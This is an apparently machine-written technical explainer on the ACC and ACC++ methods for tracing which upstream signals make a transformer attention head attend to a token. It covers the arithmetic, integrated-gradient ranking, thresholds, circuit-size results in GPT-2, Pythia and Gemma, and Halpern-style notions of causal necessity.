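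Linearity makes this easy to compute. The $n$ largest contributions always have the largest sum of any $n$, so one can sort the contributions and add them from the largest down until the total is large enough. This avoids searching the roughly $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible sets of directions in a head with 64. All the numbers come from vectors the model has already computed, which lets Franco and Crovella trace a circuit for a prompt in a single forward pass.

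Take a head with four source tokens, of which we have chosen the third, and only three directions that contribute anything.

| Direction | Contribution to the four scores | Contribution to relative attention |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 0, 3, 0 | 3.00 |
| Second | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 |
| Third | 1, 0, −1, 0 | −1.33 |
| Total | 1, 1, 3, 0 | 2.33 |

Each entry in the last column is the third score minus the average of the other three. For the second direction, the entry is $1 - 1/3$ because that direction also raises one of the other three scores. Removing one direction at a time from the destination vector gives the following results.

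| Removed direction | Remaining scores | Relative attention | Attention weight of the third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 3, 0 | 2.33 | 0.76 |
| First | 1, 1, 0, 0 | −0.67 | 0.13 |
| Second | 1, 0, 2, 0 | 1.67 | 0.61 |
| Third | 0, 1, 4, 0 | 3.67 | 0.92 |

The first direction contributes 3.00, more than the total of 2.33, so ACC selects it alone. Removing it makes relative attention negative, and the weight falls below the uniform share of 0.25, as the theorem guarantees. The second direction also helps the head attend to the third token, but the head would still attend there without it. In this example, relative attention follows the weight closely. The straight-line approximation gives 0.69, 0.13, 0.56 and 0.94 for the four rows.

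The third direction works against the chosen token, and it affects which directions ACC selects even though ACC never selects it. If it contributed nothing, relative attention would be 3.67. Removing the first direction would then not be enough to turn relative attention negative, and ACC would need the second as well. So whether one direction is enough depends on what else the model has written into the destination vector, including signals that oppose the attention being explained.

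For the second step, suppose that the first direction's contribution of 3 comes from four upstream components: 2.0 from one head, 0.8 from a feed-forward block, 0.5 from another head and −0.3 from the embedding. ACC selects the first head and the feed-forward block, because the largest contribution alone is below 2.33 but the two largest add up to 2.8. Removing their contributions along the first direction leaves scores of 1, 1, 0.2 and 0, a relative attention of −0.47 and a weight of 0.16. Removing only the first head's contribution would leave a weight of 0.30, still above the uniform share.

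ACC finds the smallest set of directions and then the smallest set of components along them, but the two sets together may not be the simplest explanation. Suppose relative attention is 5 and three directions contribute 5, 4 and −4. ACC picks the first direction. If five components each supply 1 along it, the second step has to select all five. Suppose also that one of those components supplies the whole 4 along the second direction. Removing that component's output along both directions would take away 5. ACC would report one direction and five components, although two directions and one component would also have been enough. Here, no answer has both the smallest subspace and the smallest set of components.

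### The sign change is built into the selection

ACC adds terms until their sum is at least the total, so subtracting that sum from the total leaves zero or a negative number. This is true of every head, sentence and token pair to which the method applies, and it doesn't need an experiment to confirm it. The rule for separating signal from noise that Franco and Crovella introduced in 2024 relies on the same arithmetic. It finds the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, which is what remains after removing the smallest set that reaches the total. In ACC, the terms add up to relative attention instead of the raw score, and this change made it possible to prove a theorem about what a sum of zero implies.

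Franco and Crovella describe the signals as having "a provable causal relationship to attention patterns". The proof uses only the two facts already given. The signals are selected so that removing them leaves a relative attention of zero or less, and by Jensen's inequality the attention weight is then at most $1/d$. The guarantee covers only this head's recomputed attention with everything else held fixed, so it leaves open how far the signals are necessary.

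Counting the sign changes across a thousand prompts and presenting the total as a success rate would therefore be a mistake, because the rate would be 100% with any other complete set of axes, including random ones. If relative attention came equally from all 64 directions, ACC would select all 64, leave a remainder of exactly zero, and still satisfy its criterion.

The size of the selected sets is an empirical matter. Franco and Crovella report that ACC consistently finds subspaces of very low dimension, which the arithmetic does not require. The low dimension depends on the sparse decomposition of attention over the singular directions, which a random rotation of those directions destroyed in Pythia. The effect of the signals on the model's answers is also an empirical matter, since the theorem doesn't cover what the rest of the network does with a head's output.

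### When relative attention is positive but attention is low

The theorem works in only one direction, because a token with positive relative attention can still have less than the uniform share of attention. Suppose four source tokens have scores of 5, 0, 2 and 0, and the third is again the chosen token. Its relative attention is $2 - 5/3$, or +0.33, but its weight is only 0.05, a fifth of the uniform share, because the first token has 94% of the attention. The straight-line approximation, which was close in the earlier example, gives a weight of 0.31 here.

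To see what went wrong, we can write down exactly when a weight falls to the uniform share. This happens when the chosen token's scaled score equals

$$L = \ln\left(\frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{j\neq s} e^{a_j}\right)$$

Relative attention compares the chosen score with the plain average $m$ instead. $L$ is at least as large as $m$ by Jensen's inequality, with equality only if all the competitors have the same score. Here $m$ is 1.67 and $L$ is 3.91. Any score between these two values gives a positive relative attention and a weight below $1/d$. This range widens as the competitors' scores spread out. In a long text where the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, it is about 2 points wide.

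This weakens ACC's claim to select the smallest set of signals whose removal ends the attention. Removing the selected signals does end it, since the weight is then at most $1/d$. But the set is the smallest only for relative attention. Removing a smaller set might already have pushed the weight below $1/d$ while relative attention was still positive, and ACC would have kept removing signals.

This could easily happen in practice, because heads often attend to the first token of a text by default. Suppose a destination token has 20 available source tokens. The chosen one has a scaled score of 8, the first token of the text has 6, and the other 18 have 0. The chosen token then has 88% of the attention and a relative attention of 7.68. Now suppose we remove a signal that contributed 6 to the chosen token's score and nothing to the others. The chosen token's weight falls to 1.7%, below the uniform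 share of 5%, and the first token takes 94%. By any ordinary standard, the head has stopped attending to the chosen token, but the token's relative attention is still +1.68, so ACC would have to find more signals to remove. Lowering the chosen token's score by 4.9 would have been enough to bring its weight down to 5%, but ACC requires a reduction of at least 7.68.

Relative attention can also misrank signals, particularly those that work by suppressing a competitor, because averaging divides a change in one competitor's score by $d-1$. In the IOI sentence, the final "to" has 14 available source tokens. Suppose a name mover gives "Mary" a scaled score of 4, the first "John" a score of 1 and every other token 0, so that "Mary" has 79% of the attention. Suppose also that one signal only lowers John's score by 4, while another raises Mary's score by 0.5. The two removals compare as follows.

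| Removed signal | Fall in relative attention | Attention weight of "Mary" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The one that lowers John's score by 4 | 0.31 | 25% |
| The one that raises Mary's score by 0.5 | 0.50 | 69% |

Without the first signal, "John" has a score of 5 and receives 69% of the attention. Wang and colleagues found this kind of signal in the output of the S-inhibition heads. It affects where this hypothetical head attends far more than the other signal does, but ACC would rank it lower. In a text with 1,000 tokens, lowering a single competitor's score by 4 would add only 0.004 to relative attention. Relative attention is still better than the score for "Mary" alone, but it gives a strong competitor no more weight than an irrelevant token such as a comma.

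The example also shows a limit of using the uniform share as a baseline. Without the suppressing signal, "Mary" still gets 25% of the attention, more than three times the uniform share of 7%. By that standard the head still attends to "Mary", even though "John" now gets far more. A researcher who wants to know why the head prefers one name to the other would do better to compare the names' scores directly than to compare one of them with the average of 13 others.

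The criterion is also stricter in long texts. If a token has half of the attention and all its competitors have equal scores, lowering its score by 2.2 points reduces its weight to 10%, however many competitors there are. Making its relative attention negative requires lowering the score by more than 2.9 points with 20 source tokens and more than 6.9 with 1,000. If we consider the head to have largely stopped attending to the token at 10%, then most of what ACC removes in the longer text is unnecessary.

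Franco and colleagues give this as a reason for replacing relative attention in ACC++. They write that the linear measure typically selects more components or directions than necessary, and that the extra ones add noise to the signals. When they repeated the ACC experiments on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B (a larger model from Google), the new method selected signals with fewer directions, and the circuits it traced had fewer components and connections. The circuits performed about as well as before, which suggests that much of what ACC selected was unnecessary. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing relative attention, because ACC++ also stops sooner. Its threshold is a weight of $2.5/d$, two and a half times the uniform share, and this less demanding target would shrink the selected sets even with the old measure.

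## How is the test made on the attention weight itself?

For a given head, ACC++ takes a source token that gets a lot of attention from a destination token, and looks for a small set of signals whose removal brings that token's attention weight below a threshold $\tau$. This search is harder than ACC's because the attention weight, unlike relative attention, isn't a sum of contributions, so sorting signals by contribution can't find the smallest set. ACC++ therefore estimates how much each signal matters, removes signals in that order, and recomputes the weight after each removal.

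### One component writing in one direction

Franco and colleagues define a candidate signal as what one upstream component writes along one singular direction. On the destination side, the candidate for component $c$ and direction $k$ is

$$s_{c,k}^d = u_k u_k^\top o_c^d$$

Name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small has 118 upstream components, counting the embedding, and 64 directions for each, which gives 7,552 candidates. These candidates sum to the part of the destination vector that lies in the head's singular directions. The rest of the vector has no effect on the scores, so the candidates account for the scores completely.

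Franco and Crovella's ACC chooses directions and components separately, so its signal is everything the chosen components wrote along the chosen directions. With three directions and four components, the signal includes all 12 pairs, even if only four of them matter. ACC++ can select only those four.

Pooling the pairs also helps with the earlier example, where ACC needed five components to account for a relative attention of 5. One of those components supplied 1 along the first direction and 4 along the second, so its two candidates add up to 5 and are enough.

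Each candidate contributes something to the score of every source token. ACC++ stores these contributions in a matrix $C$ with one row per candidate and one column per source token:

$$C_{ij} = s_i^\top\,\Omega\,x^j$$

For the final "to" in the IOI sentence, the matrix has 7,552 rows and 14 columns. Adding up the rows gives the head's 14 scores exactly. Removing a candidate means deleting its row, adding up the remaining rows, and applying softmax again, which doesn't require rerunning the model.

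### Removing signals from the destination or from every source

Let $M$ be a set of component-direction pairs. The destination-side removal is

$$\mathrm{do}_{\mathrm{dst}}(M):\qquad \tilde{x}^d = x^d - \sum_{(c,k)\in M} u_k u_k^\top o_c^d$$

The new scores are $\tilde{x}^{d\top}\Omega\,x^j$ for every available source token $j$, with all the source vectors unchanged.

The source-side removal uses the key-side directions and leaves the query unchanged:

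$$\mathrm{do}_{\mathrm{src}}(M):\qquad \tilde{x}^j = x^j - \sum_{(c,k)\in M} v_k v_k^\top o_c^j \qquad \text{for every } j \le d$$

The new scores are $x^{d\top}\Omega\,\tilde{x}^j$. ACC++ searches the two sides separately, so it returns two sets of signals for each token pair. Removing either set brings the weight below the threshold, even if the other side is left intact.

Removing a source signal only from the attended token would overstate its effect on the attention weight, just as it did for relative attention in the earlier example, where a component added 2, 2, 3 and 2 to four scores. If one candidate makes these same contributions to scaled scores of 1, 1, 3 and 0, removing its contribution from the attended token's score alone gives a very different result from removing its contributions from all four scores.

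| Where we remove the candidate | Remaining scores | Weight of the third token |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1, 1, 3, 0 | 76% |
| Only at the third token | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 13% |
| At all four tokens | −1, −1, 0, −2 | 53% |

Most of the drop to 13% comes from giving the other three tokens a new advantage. Removing the candidate from every source position shows what the head would do if this component had never written in this direction.

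This makes source signals a little harder to interpret in a traced circuit. Franco and colleagues draw each source edge from the component's output at the attended token, but the selection depends on what the component wrote at every token. A component that wrote almost nothing at "Mary" could still be selected because it lowered the score for "John". The edge would start at "Mary", although the effect came from what the component wrote at "John".

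### Ranking signals with integrated gradients

With the contribution matrix, it takes little compute to remove each candidate on its own and measure how far the weight falls. But the softmax weight barely changes with the score when one token scores far above the others. Suppose one of four source tokens has a scaled score of 12, the others have 0, and two candidates contribute 6 points each to the 12. Removing either candidate leaves the token with 99% of the attention, so each looks irrelevant, but removing both leaves it with 25%.

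Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to deal with this kind of problem. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so a method that looks only at the slope gives the input no credit for the change. Integrated gradients instead moves from a baseline to the actual input in a straight line and adds up the slopes along the way:

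$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Here $F$ is the function to explain, $x$ is the input and $x'$ is the baseline, which represents the absence of the cause. In ACC++, $F$ is the attention weight and the inputs are the strengths of the candidates. All the strengths are 0 at the baseline and 1 in the actual model. At the baseline every score is zero, so the head attends equally to all $d$ source tokens. The formula becomes

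$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{C_{is} - \bar{C}_i(t)}{\sqrt{R}}\; p_s(t)\,dt, \qquad \bar{C}_i(t) = \sum_{j\le d} p_j(t)\,C_{ij}$$

where $p_j(t)$ is the attention weight of token $j$ when all the scores are multiplied by $t$.

The term $\bar{C}_i(t)$ accounts for competition between source tokens. It is the candidate's average contribution to the scores of all the source tokens, weighted by the attention each one has at that point on the path. A candidate that raises every score by the same amount gets an attribution of zero, because its average equals its contribution to the chosen token. Raising a competing token's score reduces the candidate's attribution more if that token has a lot of attention than if it has little.

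At the start of the path, the attention weights are all equal, so the difference $C_{is} - \bar{C}_i(t)$ equals the candidate's contribution to relative attention multiplied by $(d-1)/d$. ACC in effect uses the slope there, while ACC++ follows the path to the end.

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the attributions always add up to the difference between the function's value at the input and its value at the baseline. For ACC++ this difference is $A_{ds} - 1/d$, so the attributions divide up the attention above the uniform share. In the earlier four-token example with three directions, the chosen token had 76% of the attention and the uniform share was 25%. Treating each direction as one candidate gives these values:

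| Direction | Contribution to the four scores | Integrated gradients | Change in weight if we remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 0, 3, 0 | 0.68 | −0.62 |
| Second | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.14 | −0.15 |
| Third | 1, 0, −1, 0 | −0.31 | +0.16 |
| Total | 1, 1, 3, 0 | 0.51 | |

The attributions put the directions in the right order. They don't match the effects of removal exactly, especially for the third direction.

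Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 calls to the network for each set of attributions. ACC++ avoids these calls because the slope of softmax has a simple formula. It approximates the integral with 64 steps of arithmetic on the contribution matrix.

### What the ranking underestimates

The attributions can be much further off for signals that suppress a competitor. In the earlier case, "Mary" has a scaled score of 4, "John" has 1 and the other 12 tokens have 0. One signal raises Mary's score by 0.5, and another lowers John's by 4. Removing them reduces the attention on "Mary" by 10 and 53 percentage points respectively, yet relative attention ranked the first signal higher. Integrated gradients gives 0.093 to the first and 0.097 to the second. This order is correct, but the gap is far too small, and the second signal's attribution is less than a fifth of the drop in attention when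 it is removed.

This happens because the path scales all the signals together. The score for "John" would be 5 without the suppression, but on the path the signals that raise it and the signal that lowers it grow at the same rate. The score therefore never goes above 1, and its attention weight never goes much above 8%. Removing only the suppressing signal gives "John" most of the attention, which doesn't happen anywhere on the path.

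Other attribution methods would produce other rankings. Sundararajan and colleagues compare their method, integrated gradients, with the Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages the results over all possible orders. When a function returns the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and baselines of 0, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, while Shapley–Shubik splits it equally. They call the choice between the two results somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the theorems that single out integrated gradients each fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so the method still rests on assumptions.

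This matters less for ACC++ than it would if the attributions were the final result, because ACC++ uses them only to order the candidates. The test uses the actual attention weight, so a poor ranking can make the selected set too large or leave out an important signal, but it can't let a set pass that fails to lower the weight.

### Greedy removal

ACC++ computes the attributions once, with all the candidates present. It then deletes the candidate with the highest remaining attribution, recomputes the attention weight, and repeats these two steps until the weight is below $\tau$. It reports the deleted candidates as the signals. In a model without query and key biases, the loop always ends if $\tau$ is above the uniform share, because deleting every candidate makes all the scores zero and brings the weight down to that share.

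The set of signals ACC++ finds may not be the smallest possible, partly because the attributions can misjudge the effect of removing a signal. Suppose that Mary's score of 4 comes from four signals that contribute 1 each, and that a fifth signal lowers John's score by 5. Integrated gradients gives 0.185 to each of Mary's four signals and 0.121 to the fifth. With 14 source tokens, ACC++ stops when Mary's weight falls below the threshold of $2.5/14$, or about 17.9%.

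| Removed signals | Mary's score | John's score | Weight of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 79% |
| One for "Mary" | 3 | 1 | 58% |
| Two for "Mary" | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Three for "Mary" | 1 | 1 | 16% |
| Only the one that suppresses "John" | 4 | 6 | 12% |

ACC++ would report three signals for "Mary" and leave out the suppressing signal, although removing that signal alone would have been enough.

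The fixed ranking causes a separate problem, because a signal's importance depends on which other signals remain. Suppose instead that two signals suppress "John", by 3.5 and 3 points, and that the score for "Mary" comes from ten signals of 0.4 each. The attributions are 0.085 and 0.073 for the suppressing signals and 0.074 for each of the ten others. ACC++ first removes the stronger suppressing signal, which leaves "Mary" with 35% of the attention.

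"John" now competes strongly with "Mary" for attention, so the remaining suppressing signal matters far more. Recomputing the attributions would give that signal 0.28, and removing it would reduce Mary's weight to 3%. But ACC++ still uses the old ranking, which places the signal last of the twelve. It therefore removes three of the signals for "Mary" before her weight falls below the threshold, selecting four signals in total when two would have been enough.

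Trying every possible set would avoid both problems, but 7,552 candidates have $2^{7552}$ subsets, too many to test. An improvement that takes less computation would be to put each selected signal back at the end and check whether the weight stays below the threshold. This would find signals that the rest of the set makes unnecessary, but it wouldn't guarantee the smallest set.

### Where the threshold comes from

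The threshold is $\tau = k/d$, where $d$ is the number of available source tokens and $k$ is between 1.5 and 2.5. To choose this range, Franco and colleagues collected the attention weights from all heads and tokens in each dataset and multiplied each weight by $d$, so that 1 corresponds to uniform attention. The cumulative distribution of these values rises steeply, then bends between 1.5 and 2.5. Most weights are below the bend, with a long tail above it.

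Franco and colleagues use $k = 2.5$ for IOI sentences in English and $k = 1.5$ for a version in four languages. A lower value produces larger circuits because the weight has to fall further. They describe the threshold as a heuristic and leave a more principled rule to future work.

The bend describes what is typical across a model's heads. It doesn't show when one particular head has stopped attending to a token, and the threshold can give strange results in a short text. With four source tokens and $k = 2.5$, the threshold is 0.625. In the four-token example, removing the second direction leaves the chosen token with 61% of the attention, more than the other three tokens combined, yet the head counts as no longer attending to it. ACC++ would select the first direction because it has the higher attribution, but the second would also pass the test on its own.

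At $k = 2.5$, the threshold is 1.25 when there are only two source tokens, as there are for the second token of a text. Attention weights cannot exceed 1, so no attention from the second token can count as high.

In long texts the problem is the reverse. With 1,000 source tokens, the threshold is 0.25%. If a token has half of the attention and its competitors have equal scores, its scaled score has to fall by 6.0 points to reach that threshold. ACC would require 6.9 points, so the new criterion is only a little less strict here. It helps much more when one competitor is far ahead of the others, because the softmax weights immediately reflect that this competitor has taken over the attention.

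In the four-token example, ACC and ACC++ select different components only because ACC++ has a more lenient threshold. ACC selected the outputs of a head and a feed-forward block along the first direction. ACC++ would stop after removing the head's output, because that lowers the attention weight to 0.30, which is below its threshold of 0.625. If the threshold were the uniform share of 0.25, ACC++ would also have to remove the feed-forward block's output, and it would select the same two components as ACC.

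### Fitting biases and positions into the token vectors

The candidates depend on a formula with one fixed QK matrix per head. GPT-2's attention doesn't quite have this form, because it adds a bias vector $b_Q$ to every query and $b_K$ to every key. ACC++ looks for a residual vector that would produce the same bias when multiplied by the query weights. This vector is $c_Q = (W_Q^\dagger)^\top b_Q$, where $W_Q^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of the query weights, a matrix with the property that $W_Q^\dagger W_Q$ is the identity. A vector $c_K$ does the same for the keys. The score is then

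$$A'_{ds} = (x^d + c_Q)^\top\,\Omega\,(x^s + c_K)$$

Pythia and Gemma use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) shows for the two-dimensional case that if a query at position $m$ turns by $m\theta$ and a key at position $n$ by $n\theta$, their dot product depends on the positions only through $n - m$. For example, suppose $\theta$ is 30 degrees and a query and a key are both $(1, 0)$ before rotation. At positions 5 and 3 they end up 60 degrees apart, with a dot product of 0.5, and the same is true at positions 12 and 10. A real head splits its dimensions into pairs and rotates each pair with its own $\theta$.

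The rotation sits between the query weights and the key weights. Instead of using a different QK matrix for each distance between tokens, as ACC did, ACC++ moves the rotation into the token vectors with two matrices:

$$M_d = W_Q\,\mathcal{R}_d\,W_Q^\dagger \qquad\qquad M_s = (W_K^\top)^\dagger\,\mathcal{R}_s^\top\,W_K^\top$$

where $\mathcal{R}_d$ and $\mathcal{R}_s$ are the rotations for the two positions. The first matrix turns the destination vector into a query, rotates it, and converts the result back into a residual vector that would give this rotated query without any further rotation. The second does the same for the source vector and its key. The score becomes

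$$A'_{ds} = (x^{d\top} M_d)\,\Omega\,(M_s\,x^s)$$

and $\Omega$ is the original $W_Q W_K^\top$ at every distance. Pythia has both biases and rotations, so ACC++ first adds the bias vectors and then applies the two matrices.

The weight matrices have to be well-conditioned as well as full rank, so that inverting them doesn't greatly magnify rounding errors. Franco and colleagues checked this for every head in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. All the condition numbers were below 1,000, and most were far lower.

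The matrices act on each component's output separately, so the destination vector is still a sum with one term per component. Direction 37 of a head now means the same entry in its singular value decomposition throughout a text. But in a model with rotations, the direction applies to the rotated vector, so the same output from a component can have a large amount along direction 37 at one position and a small amount at another. Position therefore affects the amounts along the directions in ACC++, whereas it affected the directions themselves in ACC.

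### Smaller circuits

Franco and colleagues build a circuit for each prompt by applying the test repeatedly. They start with the components that directly raise the model's score for the right answer. For each attention head among these, ACC++ finds the signals behind its attention, and each signal becomes an edge to the head from the component that wrote it. If that component is also an attention head, ACC++ explains its attention in the same way, until no heads are left. The trace stops at feed-forward blocks, so it shows that a block wrote a signal but not what led the block to write it.

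They compared the two methods on IOI and two other tasks. One asks for a pronoun of the right gender, and the other asks for a year later than the one in the prompt. These are the average numbers of edges per circuit:

| Task | Model | ACC | ACC++ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 76% |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 58% |
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 97% |
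| Gendered pronouns | GPT-2 small | 263 | 28 | 89% |
| Gendered pronouns | Pythia-160M | 132 | 52 | 61% |
| Gendered pronouns | Gemma-2 2B | 806 | 7 | 99% |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 594 | 81 | 86% |
| Later year | Pythia-160M | 177 | 88 | 50% |

The number of nodes, which are components at particular token positions, also fell. On IOI, it fell from 205 to 85 in GPT-2 small and from 688 to 87 in Gemma. Most signals in the new circuits use only one singular direction. Tracing takes 5 to 10 seconds per prompt on ordinary processors for GPT-2 small and Pythia, and about a minute on a GPU for Gemma.

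Repeated tracing probably explains much of the difference in Gemma. When a method selects an unnecessary signal from an attention head, it also has to trace why that head attended where it did, which can add more unnecessary signals. A few extra selections near the output can multiply this way over many layers. With ACC++, Gemma's IOI circuits are not much larger than GPT-2's, though with ACC they had 11 times as many edges.

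Franco and colleagues conclude that many components in ACC's circuits are spurious for the attention they were meant to explain, because ACC++ can leave them out and still meet its own criterion. But some of them may be necessary for reducing the weight to the uniform share, as ACC requires. The circuits from both methods overlap about equally well with reference circuits from earlier work, which is better evidence that ACC++ left out little of importance. Running ACC++ with $k = 1$ on the same prompts would show how much of the reduction in circuit size remains when both methods must reduce the weight to the uniform share.

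## Does the result show that the signal was necessary?

Lawyers often use a but-for test, which counts one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) starts from this test to develop a general definition of causes. Franco and Crovella state the problem that ACC solves in the same form.

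Write $A_{ds}(\mathrm{do}(M))$ for the attention weight after we remove a set of signals $M$. ACC++ finds a set for which

$$A_{ds} \ge \tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_{ds}\big(\mathrm{do}(M)\big) < \tau$$

If $M$ contains a single signal, that signal was necessary for this head to attend to this pair of tokens on this prompt, with all other inputs to the head held fixed and $\tau$ as the cutoff for attending. If $M$ contains several signals, the whole set was necessary in the same sense, but it may be that no single signal in it was.

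The result applies only to the prompt tested, because a signal that a head needed in one sentence may play no part when the same head attends in another. Halpern distinguishes general causal claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, from claims about particular events, such as that faulty brakes caused a certain accident. ACC and ACC++ support only claims about particular events.

### Direct effects

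Holding the head's other inputs fixed also limits the claim, because it leaves out the signal's indirect effects through other components. In the four-token example, the scores are 1, 1, 3 and 0, and the first direction supplies all 3 points of the third token's score. Suppose an early head writes 0.5 of those points, and a later feed-forward block writes the other 2.5 only because it read the early head's output. If we subtract the early head's signal and keep the block's output as it was, the third token still gets 65% of the attention. If the early head had never written anything, the block wouldn't have written its 2.5 points either, and the third token would have gotten 13%.

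The removal test measures only the early head's direct effect, which doesn't pass through any other component. The head's signal wasn't necessary by that measure, although the attention did depend on it. ACC would select the feed-forward block's signal, and its trace stops at feed-forward blocks, so the early head would not enter the circuit by this route.

The same limit applies to the paths in a traced circuit. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with a story from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks. Ducking saved the hiker, and the boulder caused the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Dependence at each step doesn't guarantee dependence along the whole chain. So if ACC++ finds an edge from component A to head B and another from B to head C, it doesn't follow that C's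 attention depended on A. Mueller advises reading each edge as a claim about only the two components it connects, unless A can affect C only through B. That is rare in a transformer, where many paths run in parallel.

Local tests can also find causes that a test on the model's output would miss. Mueller studied a feature that helps Pythia-70M, a small language model, continue numbered lists. An earlier analysis had kept only the components that affected the model's answer, and in its circuit this feature had no incoming edges. Mueller instead looked for components that affected the feature's own activation. In the new circuit, features that detect single numbers feed features that detect sequences of numbers, which feed features that detect increasing sequences. ACC and ACC++ similarly test the effect on a head's attention rather than on the model's answer.

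### Two components that write the same thing

Now suppose that two components each write half of the 3 points along the first direction, and that neither affects the other.

| Removed from the destination vector | Scores | Relative attention | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 1, 3, 0 | 2.33 | 0.76 |
| One component's signal | 1, 1, 1.5, 0 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Both components' signals | 1, 1, 0, 0 | −0.67 | 0.13 |

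If the threshold is the uniform share of 0.25, neither component was necessary by itself, because the head would still have attended to the third token with either one removed. But it would not have done so with both removed, so the pair was necessary. It would be wrong to report that the head needed each component, or to conclude from the two single removals that neither mattered.

This verdict depends on the threshold. With four source tokens, the ACC++ threshold of $k/d$ can be from 0.375 to 0.625, and the weight of 0.41 lies inside that range. At $k = 1.5$ neither component is necessary alone, but at $k = 2.5$ each is. The model is the same in both cases, so a claim of necessity should always include the threshold used.

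Halpern's forest fire example has the same structure as the case where neither signal is necessary. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to burn down the forest. An older definition in Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* counts the lightning as a cause, because it lets us suppose that the arsonist didn't drop the match. Halpern's 2015 definition lets us hold other facts fixed only at their actual values, so the cause is the lightning and the match together, and each is "part of a cause". Halpern sees no way to prove that any one definition is right, and judges them by their usefulness. For removal tests, "part of a cause" is the more useful description, because the reader then knows that removing this signal alone would not have been enough.

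### What membership in a removed set means

A signal can be in the removed set without being part of a cause in this sense. Halpern's definition also requires the set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the other conditions. Without this requirement, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause too.

We can look for such passengers by putting the signals back one at a time. A signal $i$ earns its place in the set if the head attends again when we restore only that signal:

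$$A_{ds}\big(\mathrm{do}(M \setminus \{i\})\big) \ge \tau$$

With the uniform share as the threshold, both members of the pair pass. Restoring either one raises the weight from 0.13 to 0.41.

ACC's selections always pass the corresponding check for relative attention. ACC selects contributions from largest to smallest and stops as soon as their sum reaches the total, so the sum would fall short if any one of them were left out. Restoring any selected direction, or any selected component within the chosen subspace, therefore makes relative attention positive again, but it may not bring the attention weight back above the uniform share.

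ACC++ has no such guarantee. The loop that Franco and colleagues describe never restores a signal it has removed. In the IOI sentence, there are again 14 source tokens, the threshold is 17.9%, and the scaled scores are 4 for "Mary", 1 for "John" and 0 for the others. Suppose one signal raises Mary's score by 1, twelve more raise it by 0.25 each, and another lowers John's score by 5. Integrated gradients gives 0.185 to the signal worth 1 point and 0.121 to the one that suppresses "John". ACC++ removes them in that order, and Mary's weight falls from 79% to 58% and then to 5%. Restoring the signal worth 1 point raises the weight only to 12%, still below the threshold. That signal was therefore unnecessary, and ACC++ selected it only because it ranked first.

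A set in which every signal passes may still not be the smallest possible. In an earlier example, two signals suppressed "John" by 3.5 and 3 points, and ten signals each raised Mary's score by 0.4. ACC++ selected the stronger suppressing signal and three of the signals for "Mary". All four pass, because restoring any one of them brings Mary's weight back above the threshold, to 19% for each of the three small ones and 53% for the suppressing signal. But the two suppressing signals alone would have been enough.

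Restoring signals one at a time is also an incomplete check of minimality. The weight can rise when one signal returns and fall again when a second joins it, for instance if each lowers one competitor's score and raises another's. To rule this out for a set of 20 signals, we would have to test about a million subsets instead of 20. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) formalizes several notions of minimality for circuits in general, gives search algorithms with provable guarantees, and applies them to vision models.

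We learn even less about a signal when ACC leaves it out of the set. Suppose that six components instead of two share the 3 points equally. Relative attention is 2.33, so ACC selects five of them, which contribute 2.5 in total, and leaves out the sixth. The sixth differs from the others only in where the program happened to list it. Halpern compares such cases to an election that one candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. No single supporter decided the result, but many different groups of them were large enough to have changed it.

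A graded measure avoids this arbitrary division. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a "degree of responsibility" that Chockler and Halpern proposed ten years earlier. For a given component, it equals $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ here is the smallest number of other components that would have to change before that component made the difference. With the uniform share as the threshold, each of the two equal components has a responsibility of 1/2, and each of the six has 1/5, including the one that ACC left out.

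### When a backup is waiting

Philosophers distinguish two ways an event can have more causes than it needs. In overdetermination, several causes act together and each would have been enough alone, like the lightning and the match. In preemption, one cause produces the event and thereby stops another from producing it. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later.

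Both cases are a problem for the simple but-for test. The philosopher David Lewis, who gave the counterfactual theory its modern form in 1973, said that one event causally depends on another if the first would have occurred with the second and would not have occurred without it. The bottle's breaking does not depend on Suzy's throw, because Billy's rock would have broken it anyway. As Mueller recounts, Lewis held that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, and he extended the theory to chains of dependence.

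Halpern solves this by holding some of the actual facts fixed. Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If we keep that fact and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was a cause. No fact we could hold fixed makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) applies the same definition to a refused loan. Holding the result of an intermediate check at its actual value shows that the applicant's gender was a cause of the refusal. If we recompute the check instead, the refusal stands and gender seems irrelevant.

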